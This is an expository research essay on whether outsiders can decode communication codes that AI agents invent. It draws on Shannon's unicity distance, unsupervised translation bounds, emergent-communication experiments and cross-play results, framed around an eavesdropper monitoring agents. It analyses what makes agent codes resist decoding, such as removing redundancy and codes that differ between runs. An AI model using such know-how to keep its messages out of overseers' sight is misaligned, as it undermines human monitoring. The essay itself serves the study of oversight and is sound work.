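A better search can't help when a wrong translation fits the evidence as well as the right one. The simplest cause is symmetry, where some parts of a structure can trade places without changing it. For example, if dog, wolf and jellyfish are all equally similar, all six ways of assigning their names fit perfectly. If dog and wolf instead have a similarity of 0.9 and each has 0.2 with jellyfish, two assignments fit, so we can identify the jellyfish but can't tell the dog from the wolf. A single assignment fits only when all three similarities differ.

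Whole distributions can have symmetries too. If you swap every value in a bell curve centered on 10 with its mirror image, so that 12 becomes 8 and 8 becomes 12, the curve stays the same. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why matching two distributions doesn't determine a translation. If the right translation turns one distribution into the other, so does taking the mirror image and then translating. Under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has rearrangements that leave it unchanged.

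Trained networks make such mistakes. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) describes an experiment with CycleGAN, an image translator that uses adversarial and cycle-consistency losses like those in vec2vec. Researchers trained it to translate a set of handwritten digits into the same set. The networks learned to swap digits, such as 2s and 6s, instead of finding the obvious solution of leaving every digit unchanged.

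According to *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018), these two losses can't remove the ambiguity, separately or together. When such a system succeeds, it must be partly because of which maps its networks can express. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (2017) builds on the idea that the meaningful map is usually the simplest one that preserves the distribution. In its example, infinitely many maps preserve the distribution, but a minimal network can express only two of them. Both look meaningful, so simplicity doesn't determine which is right.

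One known pair is sometimes enough to pick out the right translation. The mirror leaves only the value 10 in place, so a pair anywhere else on the curve rules it out. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single random pair determines the whole map if each input feature affects only some of the output features, in a pattern that distinguishes the input features. They report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels. The condition suits images, where many changes are local, but not a general rotation between two text encoders, which mixes every coordinate into every other. An eavesdropper therefore can't count on one pair being enough.

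### How much text a unique solution takes

Even without symmetry, a short message can fit several translations by chance. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much text it takes to rule out the wrong ones. His simplest example is a cipher that shifts every letter of an English passage by the same number of places, which gives 26 possible keys. After three letters of one passage, four keys still produced fairly probable English. After four letters, two did, and after five, only the right one did.

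This works because English is redundant. A letter chosen freely from 26 could carry 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The redundancy D is the difference, 3.2 bits. Each extra letter therefore divides the number of wrong keys that still give readable text by about 2^3.2, or 9. If H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, in bits, the wrong keys run out after about

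U = H(K) / D

symbols. Shannon called U the unicity distance. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys. That is 88.4 bits, so U is about 28 letters. Shannon found this roughly right in practice. It's usually easy to find several readings of a 20-letter cryptogram, while a 30-letter one nearly always has only one.

Suppose an agent code only relabels 64 symbols whose statistics we already know. There are 64! possible relabelings, or about 296 bits of uncertainty. A decoder would need about 296 symbols if each had one bit of redundancy, and nearly 3,000 if each had a tenth of a bit. With no redundancy, no amount of text would be enough. Shannon proved that a code resists decoding this completely exactly when encrypting with one key and decrypting with another always leaves the probabilities of the messages unchanged. The same condition makes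 the mirror image undetectable.

The figure of 296 symbols is optimistic. People who solve English ciphers know how often each English letter and word occurs, but an eavesdropper may not know how often agents mention each thing they discuss. Agents under pressure to be brief also remove redundancy, as they did in the alien-treatment game when they wrote "lf gnt" for "left, gentle". Shannon suggested something similar, deleting the vowels before encrypting a message, which he thought would make the unicity distance three or four times longer.

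A solution can be hard to find even when there is enough text to make it unique. A machine that tried a million keys per second would need over six trillion years, on average, to solve a substitution cipher. People solve them quickly because they can test part of a key at a time, for instance by guessing which symbol stands for "e" and checking how often it appears. If every test eliminated half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Shen and Smith (2025), in *Alice*, trained a neural network on about 1,500 of these ciphers, and it then solved others it hadn't seen. A code that gave no feedback on partial guesses would be much harder to solve, even with plenty of text.

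### Choosing the translator that makes the most sense

A substitution cipher hides a language that the solver already knows. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, deals with messages that may differ from English in both structure and subject matter. To define a correct translation, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who speaks both English and the language of whales. A translator's error is the share of messages that it translates differently from her. Because the mermaid is imaginary, the decoder has to judge translations in some other way.

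One proposal is to use a prior, a function ρ(y) that gives the probability of the text y as a translation. A language model can supply this prior. GPT-3, for example, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". A prompt can adapt the prior to the speaker. Without a prompt, GPT-3 gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", it gave the squid sentence over 5,000 times the probability of the cheeseburger sentence.

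Given messages x₁ to xₘ and a family of candidate translators, the decoder chooses the translator f that minimizes

Σᵢ log [ 1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)) ]

Maximum likelihood selects the translator whose output is most plausible overall. A wrong translator can sometimes produce a plausible sentence, but it has to use the same rules everywhere. If it turns "reef" into "ocean basin", a later remark about sea turtles at the basin will look odd, because turtles don't live that deep. In one such example, GPT-3 gave the correct version about 1,000 times the probability of the version with the basin.

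The output has to be plausible English, but it doesn't have to resemble a typical sample of English. A good translation of whale sounds, for example, would presumably never mention smartphones. This looser requirement avoids a limitation of the vec2vec experiments, where both sets of vectors came from texts with the same mix of topics, but it rules out fewer wrong translators.

### Sharks, salmon and the limits of more data

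Goldwasser and colleagues analyze two simplified kinds of language. The first is a web of facts, in which each sentence links one thing to another. Suppose we have four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). We also have three in Welsh: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence, and "shark" is the only animal that does so in English, so "siarc" must mean "shark". "Siarc" appears with "eog" in the third sentence, so "eog" must mean "salmon", and the second sentence then shows that "bennog" means "herring". Of the 24 ways to assign the three Welsh animals to the four English ones, only this one turns every Welsh sentence into an English sentence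 on the list.

Without "bwytaodd siarc siarc", a second assignment would also fit, in which "siarc" is salmon, "eog" is herring and "bennog" is mysidacea. Hearing the other two sentences more often would not rule it out.

In the general model, the known language has n words and the unknown one has r words, each of which corresponds to one of the n. Each possible sentence in the known language is plausible with probability p. For each pair of words that both languages share, the unknown language agrees with the known one with probability α, and otherwise includes the sentence at random, again with probability p. So α measures common ground, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. After m sentences, with at least 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

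log n / (α² p r) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The first term comes from comparing right and wrong translations. If α and p are both 0.5, a correctly translated sentence is absent from the known language a quarter of the time, and a wrongly translated one is absent half the time. For this difference to be distinguishable from chance, a wrong translator has to mistranslate a number of sentences proportional to 1/α² times the logarithm of the number of rival translators. There are at most n^r rivals, so the logarithm is at most r log n. Dividing r log n / α² by the roughly p r² sentences in the unknown language gives the first term.

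The product p × r is roughly the number of facts in which a given word is the eater. A richer language has more of these facts, and each is another chance to catch a wrong translation. With four times as many facts per word, half as much common ground would give the same first term.

More data shrinks only the second term, which measures how much of the unknown language the decoder hasn't heard. The first term remains even after the decoder has heard every sentence, because the facts may fit more than one assignment, as they did in the example without the cannibal sharks.

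The guarantee is too weak to use as a forecast. The full theorem multiplies the first term by 64, so with 10,000 known words and α at 0.5, each unknown word would need over 2,300 facts before the guaranteed error fell below 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues got more encouraging results in very small experiments, where they generated random languages, with 10 words in the known one, and tried every possible translator. Errors fell as α rose, with 9 unknown words, and as the number of unknown words rose from 1 to 10, with α held at 0.5. Ten words have about 3.6 million possible assignments, but a realistic vocabulary has far too many to try.

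### Ruling out nonsense

The second model makes no assumptions about words or facts. It supposes that a random share α of all possible texts is nonsense that never appears in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A decoder discards any translator that produces nonsense. If log|Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify one translator in the family Θ, and |T| is roughly the number of different messages in the unknown language, then with at least 99% probability the error is at most of the order of

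log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

If a translator gets a share ε of messages wrong, each message has a chance of about αε of exposing it, so it survives m messages with a probability of about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| translators, the bad ones are likely to be ruled out once αεm exceeds log|Θ|, which gives the bound. This is close to Shannon's calculation, with log|Θ| in place of the uncertainty about the key and αε in place of the redundancy. Repeated messages can't expose anything new, so the useful value of m is limited to the number of different messages. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of translators no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

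They tested the model with 100,000 random translators and up to 100 messages, and errors fell as α rose. By the formula above, eliminating nearly all the wrong translators should take about 23 messages if half of all texts are nonsense, and about 115 if a tenth are. But random translators are easy to eliminate because they get nearly everything wrong. A translator that gets nearly everything right, but makes an error that rarely sounds odd, is harder to eliminate.

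Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of swapping "left" and "right". Almost every English sentence with one of these words is still plausible with the other, so a translator that swaps them throughout can translate a very large number of messages without producing an implausible sentence. This error might hardly matter in everyday conversation, but it would reverse the meaning of instructions to a robot.

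### How convergence and common ground fit together

The bounds suggest that convergence reduces the common ground a decoder needs, although this is an inference that no one has proved. Convergence shrinks the family of candidate translators, and common ground rules out members of that family. The larger the family, the more common ground the decoder needs.

Specifying an arbitrary matching between a million document vectors from one model and a million from another takes over 18 million bits, and the number grows with every document. If the distances between vectors are the same in both models, the decoder only has to consider rotations and reflections. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders, specifying a rotation takes 294,528 numbers, or about 2.4 million bits at eight bits each, no matter how many documents there are.

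The nonsense bound would still require millions of messages, but mini-vec2vec found its maps with tens of thousands. The bound assumes that the decoder learns only whether each translation is plausible. A vector also has a position relative to thousands of others, which provides much more information than a yes-or-no judgment.

Both bounds assume that the family includes the true translator, but a family can become too small to include it. If two models share neighborhoods but not exact distances, no rotation maps one perfectly onto the other, and the best-scoring rotation might be wrong. This may explain the failure on radiology images, where useless maps outscored the one that Yin and colleagues fitted to true pairs. Allowing more flexible maps would bring the true translator back into the family, but it would also add many more wrong ones.

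The kind of code matters for the same reason. If a code builds its messages from reusable parts, the decoder only needs to learn what each part means. For example, a word-for-word translator for 100,000 words takes about 1.5 million bits to specify. If each message had an unrelated meaning, the decoder would have to learn every message separately, so log|Θ| would grow as fast as the language and the bound would guarantee nothing.

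### What else the theory assumes

Both bounds also assume that translation loses nothing, so two different messages never have the same translation. This is unrealistic for latent messages, since a hidden state may hold far more information than one English sentence can. The assumption can also fail when the target language lacks the words. Goldwasser and colleagues suppose that their mermaid might have to translate some whale sounds as "(something about echolocation)".

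Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version for lossy translation that balances how plausible the translation is against how well the original message can be reconstructed from it. If plausibility gets too much weight, the translator that scores best turns every message into "Hello". They don't prove an error bound for this version, partly because success is hard to define.

A decoder also needs a good prior, but a strong prior can add content that was not in the message. When Levy and colleagues translated an agent's message about a picture, their system added the words "and a mouse", although no mouse was visible. A strong prior can also hide unusual content, which is more worrying for anyone monitoring agents. If agents discussed something very unusual, the correct translation would look implausible, and maximum likelihood would favor a translator that turned it into something ordinary.

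Fluent output doesn't show that a translator works. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a partial check. The translator handles each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A language model then judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or shuffled. A translator that invents fluent text for each turn can't make the turns fit together, so it should score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

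In a test of this check, 15 language models translated Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little training data. For individual articles, the shuffle score had a correlation of 0.54 with a score based on comparison with the English version. For each translator's average, the correlation was 0.96. It was 0.78 for ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had designed to be unlike human ones, but there the translators received a description of the language, which an eavesdropper wouldn't have.

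Paradise and colleagues point out that the check can fail even for a perfect translator. If cows only ever say "I'm here. Where are you?", their conversation makes just as much sense in any order. The check also can't detect symmetries. A translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout leaves the conversation just as coherent.

### Does matching structure settle what a message is about?

So far, a correct translation has meant one that agrees with the mermaid's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a deeper doubt about what a match between structures can establish. It questions the claim by Huh and colleagues that networks are converging on a representation of reality.

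The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed a puzzle called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused an error. But the state matches "dog or horse in bad light" even better than it matches "dog", and on that reading there was no error. We can't tell from correlation alone which reading is right. Scores such as CKA measure only how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs, so we can't tell from a high score either.

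Two vision models trained on photographs in which wolves almost always stand in snow might both develop a vector that responds to snow rather than to wolves. The two vectors would match perfectly, and a decoder who had labeled the first model's vector "wolf" would read "wolf" whenever the second model was shown a husky in snow. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

One influential reply, called teleosemantics, is that a state's content depends on its function. On this view, the brain state represents dogs if it evolved to help animals respond to dogs, even though horses sometimes trigger it. Language models didn't evolve, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and feedback can also give a state its function, and that its content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. They recommend tracing how a network's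 internal states contribute to its success and failure at particular tasks.

Landau and Keren are right that similarity scores can't establish the strong claim about reality. Their appeal to the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues is less convincing, because those results concern chance similarity. The disjunction problem would remain even if two networks matched perfectly and chance played no part.

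The objection matters less for decoding. Landau and Keren accept that the platonic hypothesis can be read more modestly, as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of their data. That is enough for decoding. If a vector plays the same role in the sender as the "wolf" vector does in a model we understand, we know as much about the sender's vector as we do about our own. Any confusion between wolves and snow in our model will carry over, but we can look for it in our model.

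How a receiver responds to a message is also evidence of the kind that Shea's account requires. Suppose a receiver gets the disputed signal and has to choose between a wolf on grass and a husky in snow. If it reliably picks the wolf, "snow" is the wrong translation, even if it fits the geometry well.

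## Do codes that agents invent keep the shared structure?

An emergent code is made of symbols instead of vectors, so it can preserve the geometry of the sender's representations only through which string of symbols the agents assign to each input. The agents settle these assignments during training, which doesn't require them to give similar inputs similar strings.

### How agents come to share a code

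Most research on emergent codes uses the image-picking game described earlier, called the referential game, which is a variant of a signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The sender's vision network turns a target image into a vector. A learned layer converts this vector into the sender's own representation, and a small network emits symbols one at a time. The receiver turns the string into a vector, compares it with its own representations of several candidate images, and picks the closest. Both agents learn only from whether the pick was right. Gradient descent can train the receiver. The sender is harder to train because choosing a symbol is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through, so researchers often use reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after a success and less likely after a failure.

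The agents' success doesn't depend on which symbol they use for what. If we swapped symbols 5 and 9 in both networks, every game would end the same way. With 64 symbols and six positions there are about 69 billion possible messages, and the agents could use any of them for any image as long as the receiver had learned the assignment. Two pairs of agents with identical vision can therefore end up with unrelated codes. An arbitrary code is harder to decode than a rotated space because it can destroy all the distances between images.

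Invented codes may still have some structure, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs unless training pushes the outputs apart. A sender may therefore use similar messages for similar images without being rewarded for it.

### Measuring how much geometry survives

The usual measure is topographic similarity, which Levy and colleagues define as

TopSim = ρ(d_input, d_message)

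Here d_input lists the distance between the vectors for each pair of inputs, and d_message lists the edit distance between the corresponding messages. Edit distance is the smallest number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one message into the other. The Spearman rank correlation ρ measures how similarly the two lists rank the pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

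The table shows three possible codes for the three animals, using the distances from run A of the three-word network.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | AA | AA | AA |
| wolf | AB | CD | CB |
| jellyfish | CD | AB | CD |
| edits, dog to wolf (distance 1.4) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| edits, dog to jellyfish (distance 6.0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| edits, wolf to jellyfish (distance 7.1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
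| topographic similarity | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

Agents would win every game with any of the three codes, but only the first code gives the dog and the wolf similar messages. Its score is below 1 because two-symbol messages can't show that the jellyfish is slightly farther from the wolf than from the dog.

Replacing A with X and B with Y throughout a code changes none of its edit distances. So a code can keep the sender's geometry even though its symbols are arbitrary, and a decoder without pairs could use this kind of structure. But computing the score, like computing neighbor overlap, requires knowing which input produced each message. The score also misses some structure. If every message is a single symbol, all the edit distances are 1 and the correlation is undefined, even if the order of the symbols across messages would reveal a lot.

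### Translating a code without pairs

Levy and colleagues made the first known attempt to translate emergent codes without paired data. Their agents saw photographs from COCO and sent messages of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The receiver chose among ten pictures, and the four versions of the game differed in the kind of wrong pictures they used.

To build the translator, Levy and colleagues took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages, so that one network handled both languages. They then gave it two exercises. In denoising, the network learns to restore sentences in which some words have been shuffled, dropped or blanked out. In back-translation, it translates a sentence into the other language and learns to recover the original from the translation. Back-translation resembles vec2vec's cycle-consistency loss, and it likewise can't rule out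 a consistent swap of two meanings.

| Game | Wrong pictures | Correct picks | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | anything in the collection | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
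| Untrained agents | | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each photograph has five human captions, and Levy and colleagues used the score for the caption that matched best. The CLIP score measures how well the translation matches the photograph. COCO's human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so even the best game's translations cover less than a third of the distance between the untrained agents' score and the human captions' score.

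The translations usually named the main object or activity but missed details. For example, a woman on a tennis court was translated as a man, and a black shirt as a blue one. These examples come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so a typical translation is worse.

The untrained agents are too easy a comparison. Their BLEU score of 0.07 suggests that the translator didn't produce normal captions for their messages. A program that ignored the messages and printed random COCO captions would share phrases such as "a man riding a" with many of the references, and would probably score well above 0.07. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of a score between 6 and 9 comes from the messages. The same system scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions, and translated a caption about two zebras as one about a herd of elephants. But it had about 30,000 Chinese captions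 to learn from, compared with messages about some 118,000 photographs, so the lower score doesn't show that the codes are easier to translate than Chinese.

The messages themselves provide better evidence. Levy and colleagues took photographs that each contained one labeled type of object, and guessed that each message stood for the type it most often accompanied. These guesses had an F-score of 0.643 across 12 types, so the messages do carry categories, if loosely. The researchers also found that, on average, fewer than 7% of the messages in the test were new, meaning not seen in training, so the code works more like a stock of ready-made labels than a language with reusable parts.

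The codes and their translations varied with the game the agents played. Telling giraffes from other giraffes produced the code that used the fewest symbols, even though the task should call for detailed descriptions. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on simple visual cues such as camera angle, background and object size. Telling giraffes from other animals produced the most varied code and the worst translations. The best translations came from the game in which every picture belonged to a different category, perhaps because naming the category was enough to win. Codes with higher topographic similarity also tended to score better on METEOR, a translation metric that accepts synonyms. That fits the idea that a code is easier to decode when it preserves more of the geometry, but Levy and colleagues translated only three codes per game.

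Levy and colleagues compared codes from different runs of the same game and found almost no correlation between the translation scores for individual photographs. If some photographs were simply hard to describe, those photographs should have tended to score low across codes. The researchers conclude that each run produces its own code, with no common standard.

Several features of the experiment made translation easier than it would be for an eavesdropper. The English captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents had seen, so the captions and messages covered the same scenes in similar proportions. The agents shared a vision network already trained to sort photographs into human categories. Levy and colleagues also tried many alphabet sizes and message lengths and kept the ones that gave the best results.

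### Codes from different runs

Cross-play pairs a sender from one training run with a receiver from another, which directly tests whether codes differ between runs. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) applies this test to a simulated robot task instead of an image game. A drone could see which of four sectors contained a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. At each step the drone sent one of four symbols.

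Across 25 runs, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their training partners. They succeeded 14.4% of the time across all 600 pairings of agents from different runs. A hand-written program that drove to a sector without using messages reached the goal 24.2% of the time, so messages from an agent trained in a different run seem to have been worse than none.

If each code just named the four sectors, any two codes would be related by one of the 24 possible relabelings of four symbols, and applying the right one would restore nearly full success. The best single relabeling that Chauhan and Bera could construct recovered about 17% of the lost success. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated that at least 77% of the loss remained. A shuffled relabeling, which should have recovered nothing, recovered 9%, so part of the 17% is probably due to chance.

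The codes must therefore differ in what their symbols mean, as well as in their labels. Chauhan and Bera tested several possible meanings and found that the symbols carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle had to steer. Relabeling can't turn a code whose symbols mean "north sector" and "east sector" into one whose symbols mean "turn left" and "turn right". Within a run, guessing the sector from the symbol was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. When the rule for guessing the sector from the symbol was applied to another run after relabeling, it was right 41.6% of the time.

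This is strong evidence that the codes aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't decode them. The receivers had learned to drive as well as to interpret symbols, and a driving policy can fail badly when familiar signals arrive at unfamiliar moments. The result does rule out compiling a dictionary from one run and using it on the next.

Chauhan and Bera also prove that under certain conditions all the best possible codes are equivalent. One can turn any of them into any other by relabeling the symbols, where the relabeling may change with the context that both agents share. The main conditions are:

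1. The channel is too narrow for the agents to do as well as they could with unlimited communication.
2. The tasks are varied enough that using one message for two different purposes always costs something.
3. No two codes that group situations differently are equally good.

The third condition excludes ties. If the drone had only three symbols for the four sectors, it would have to use one symbol for two of them. If all the sectors were alike, any of the six possible pairs would work equally well. Relabeling the symbols can't turn a code that merges north and east into one that merges south and west. In one small example that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, the tied best codes formed two groups that no relabeling could connect.

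The theorem allows a separate relabeling for each context, so they tried that too. This recovered about 15% of the lost success, slightly less than a single relabeling did. They blame a lack of data. Episodes ended when the vehicle reached its goal, so two of the four contexts averaged only about nine and two time steps, far too few to fit a relabeling. They conclude that the experiment could not test the theorem. That conclusion seems right for two other reasons. The theorem describes the best possible codes, and trained agents may learn worse ones. Four symbols are enough to name four sectors, and a hand-designed code succeeded 99.9% of the time, so the channel was probably not narrow enough to meet the first condition.

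Agents with unrelated codes can adjust to each other quickly if they keep training. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that heard sounds with a receiver that saw pictures, then gave the sender a new partner that had trained on sounds. The new pair's success rate started at 9.2%, about the level of guessing, and reached 53.3% after two passes through the data and 75.4% after 15. Meanwhile, success with the original partner fell from 82.5% to 77.7% because the sender was changing its code. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, found that a new vision network could also learn a community's existing code very easily. But a newcomer in training finds out which picture each message meant, feedback that an eavesdropper may never get.

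Two agents can cooperate perfectly without agreeing on what their symbols mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), a sender saw the state of its surroundings and a receiver in a separate place chose an action, without the sender seeing the action or the receiver seeing the state. Suppose agent A says "ba" in state 1 and B responds with the right action, while B says "ba" in state 2 and A responds with the right action for that state. Every exchange succeeds, but each agent uses "ba" in one sense when sending and in another when receiving. Some pairs in the experiment developed such habits and then failed to coordinate with a third agent. Groups of three or more agents that all interacted with one another always arrived at shared meanings. Someone decoding messages between two agents might therefore need a separate dictionary for each direction.

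### What pulls a code toward or away from the representation

A code could preserve the agents' geometry and still be hard to read if playing the game changed that geometry. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found a large change. Their sender saw two pictures of different kinds of object and sent one of 100 symbols to indicate which was the target. Both agents received vectors from the same pretrained vision network, but each learned its own way of transforming them. To compare the spaces, Bouchacourt and Baroni computed the cosine similarity between every pair of images in each space, then the rank correlation between the resulting lists.

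In the 96 runs out of 100 that succeeded, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the vision network's. In the four failed runs, the agents correlated less with each other, at 0.39, and more with the vision network, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. The successful agents had moved away from the vision network's similarities together. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

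The agents also won 95% of games played with random noise in place of pictures, where guessing would win half. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, such as "the brighter one". A dictionary from symbols to objects could not translate such a code, because the symbol for a picture would depend on the other picture shown with it.

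Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer vision network, DINOv2, in a game where the sender saw only the target. Across training setups, the code's topographic similarity rose with the agreement between the two agents' representations (correlation 0.838). They suggest that structured messages make it easier for the receiver to align with the sender. If so, high topographic similarity may partly reflect how well two agents have adapted to each other, and doesn't guarantee that the messages describe pictures as a person would.

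They then added a penalty to the training:

penalty = (1 − r_SR) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_RI)

Each r is a rank correlation like the one Bouchacourt and Baroni used, between sender and receiver (SR), sender and input (SI), or receiver and input (RI). The penalty stopped the drift, keeping the representations close to DINOv2's, and raised topographic similarity without reducing success. But the messages were no better at distinguishing which object did what to which on Winoground, a set of picture pairs such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree.

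Some of this evidence for drift is less worrying than it looks. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' setup, each agent's representation is a linear transformation of DINOv2's vectors, followed by a rescaling. This can change many of the similarities between vectors while keeping most of the information, as in run C of the three-word network. The agents' success with noise is also ambiguous, because a code that works for noise may still be useful for meaningful inputs, just as map coordinates can locate both an empty patch of ocean and a city.

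So far, both agents have had the same vision. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) varied how similar the agents' vision was. The agents received no reward for success. One agent proposed a string of five symbols for a photograph, and the other decided whether to adopt it by comparing how well that string and one of its own fitted its visual features. The agents then swapped roles. The first three columns of numbers are rank correlations between lists of distances, and the last shows how often one agent's message picked out the right photograph from ten in the other agent's space.

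| Vision networks | Between the two visions | Between the two codes | Between code and other agent's vision | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, identical copies | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 75.5% |
| DINOv2, larger and smaller | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 62.0% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 35.5% |

Agents with more similar vision developed more similar codes, which carried more information about the photographs. Agents using the least similar pair of networks shared fewer and vaguer messages, which fitted DINOv2's geometry better than MAE's. These results are the clearest support for the idea that representational convergence affects messages, though they come from three pairs of networks with three runs each. The third column is less encouraging for a decoder, because even when both agents had the same vision, their codes resembled each other far more than they resembled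 that vision. Some loss is unavoidable, since a code with a limited number of messages can't reproduce fine differences in distance.

Agents can also agree on codes that convey little. When Ochiai and colleagues had the agents accept every proposal, the agents' codes still agreed fairly well (0.77), but the average number of different messages fell from 91 to about 4. A shared code doesn't imply similar representations either. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), agents with different simulated bodily signals came to agree on categories of emotion, but they agreed mostly in their symbols and much less in their underlying representations.

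The task a code serves seems to matter more than how faithful the agents' vision is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues kept the vision faithful and got no improvement on their hardest test. Bouchacourt and Baroni changed the game so that the receiver saw different photographs from the sender, though of the same two kinds of object, and the agents could rely less on quirks of a particular picture. On a standardized scale, the average similarity of pictures of the same kind of object fell from 1.94 in the vision network to 0.57 in the original game, but only to 1.07 in the new one. Having more partners has a similar effect, since a private habit that suits one partner will confuse another.

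The opposite conditions, which include a single partner, few alternatives to tell apart, and a sender that can see those alternatives and describe only the difference, detach a code from the representation. A code can also be unnecessary when agents have another source of information, and its messages might then mean nothing. When Chauhan and Bera had two simulated humanoids carry an object by fixed handles, agents without messages succeeded as often as agents with them, because each could feel what the other was doing.

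Pitzer and Mihai found that shorter messages made the sender more consistent within each category, which should help a decoder. But when the sender and receiver had different senses, cutting messages from 50 bits to 5 reduced success from 85% to 70%, so some of the content was lost.

Agents that work with many partners on changing tasks would probably develop codes that match their representations more closely than the codes in these two-player games do. This is a guess, because most of the experiments use small networks and a single task.

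### Translating by situation

Messages are much easier to decode when the decoder knows what the sender was looking at. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) search for rules in messages about labeled pictures. Their program groups the messages by a property, such as the presence of a circle, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in all the groups. If every message about a circle has symbol 7 in third place, and messages about other shapes don't, a 7 there probably means "circle".

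This finds rules only if a symbol in a given place has a stable meaning, which isn't always true. When Pitzer and Mihai flipped the last bit of messages about hearts from 0 to 1, success on hearts fell to chance. But that bit was 0 for every other category too, so it couldn't stand for "heart", and its effect depended on the bits around it.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, translated whole messages instead. Their agents exchanged vectors of 64 numbers, but the method would also work for symbols. It treats a message and an English phrase as translations of each other if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. For a message z and a phrase z′, the mismatch is

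q(z, z′) = E[ Σ β(z) log( β(z) / β(z′) ) ]

where β(z) is the probability of each situation the sender might be in, given the message and what the listener can see. The sum runs over those situations, and E averages over the contexts in which the two might occur. The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. If the sender uses a message eight times as often inside an intersection as outside it, the message is strong evidence that the sender is inside.

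One of their games had two cars that couldn't see each other and had to cross an intersection. Suppose a car can be in three situations, and a vector message and two phrases lead to these beliefs:

| | Approaching | In the intersection | Gone | Mismatch with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vector message | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "going in" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| "I'm done" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 |

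"Going in" is the better translation. Nobody has to pair a message with a phrase, because the situations connect the two.

Andreas and colleagues prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2q) on average compared with one who knows the original language, where q is the mismatch between a message and its translation. This guarantee is loose, since even a mismatch of 0.04 allows a loss of more than a quarter of the maximum reward.

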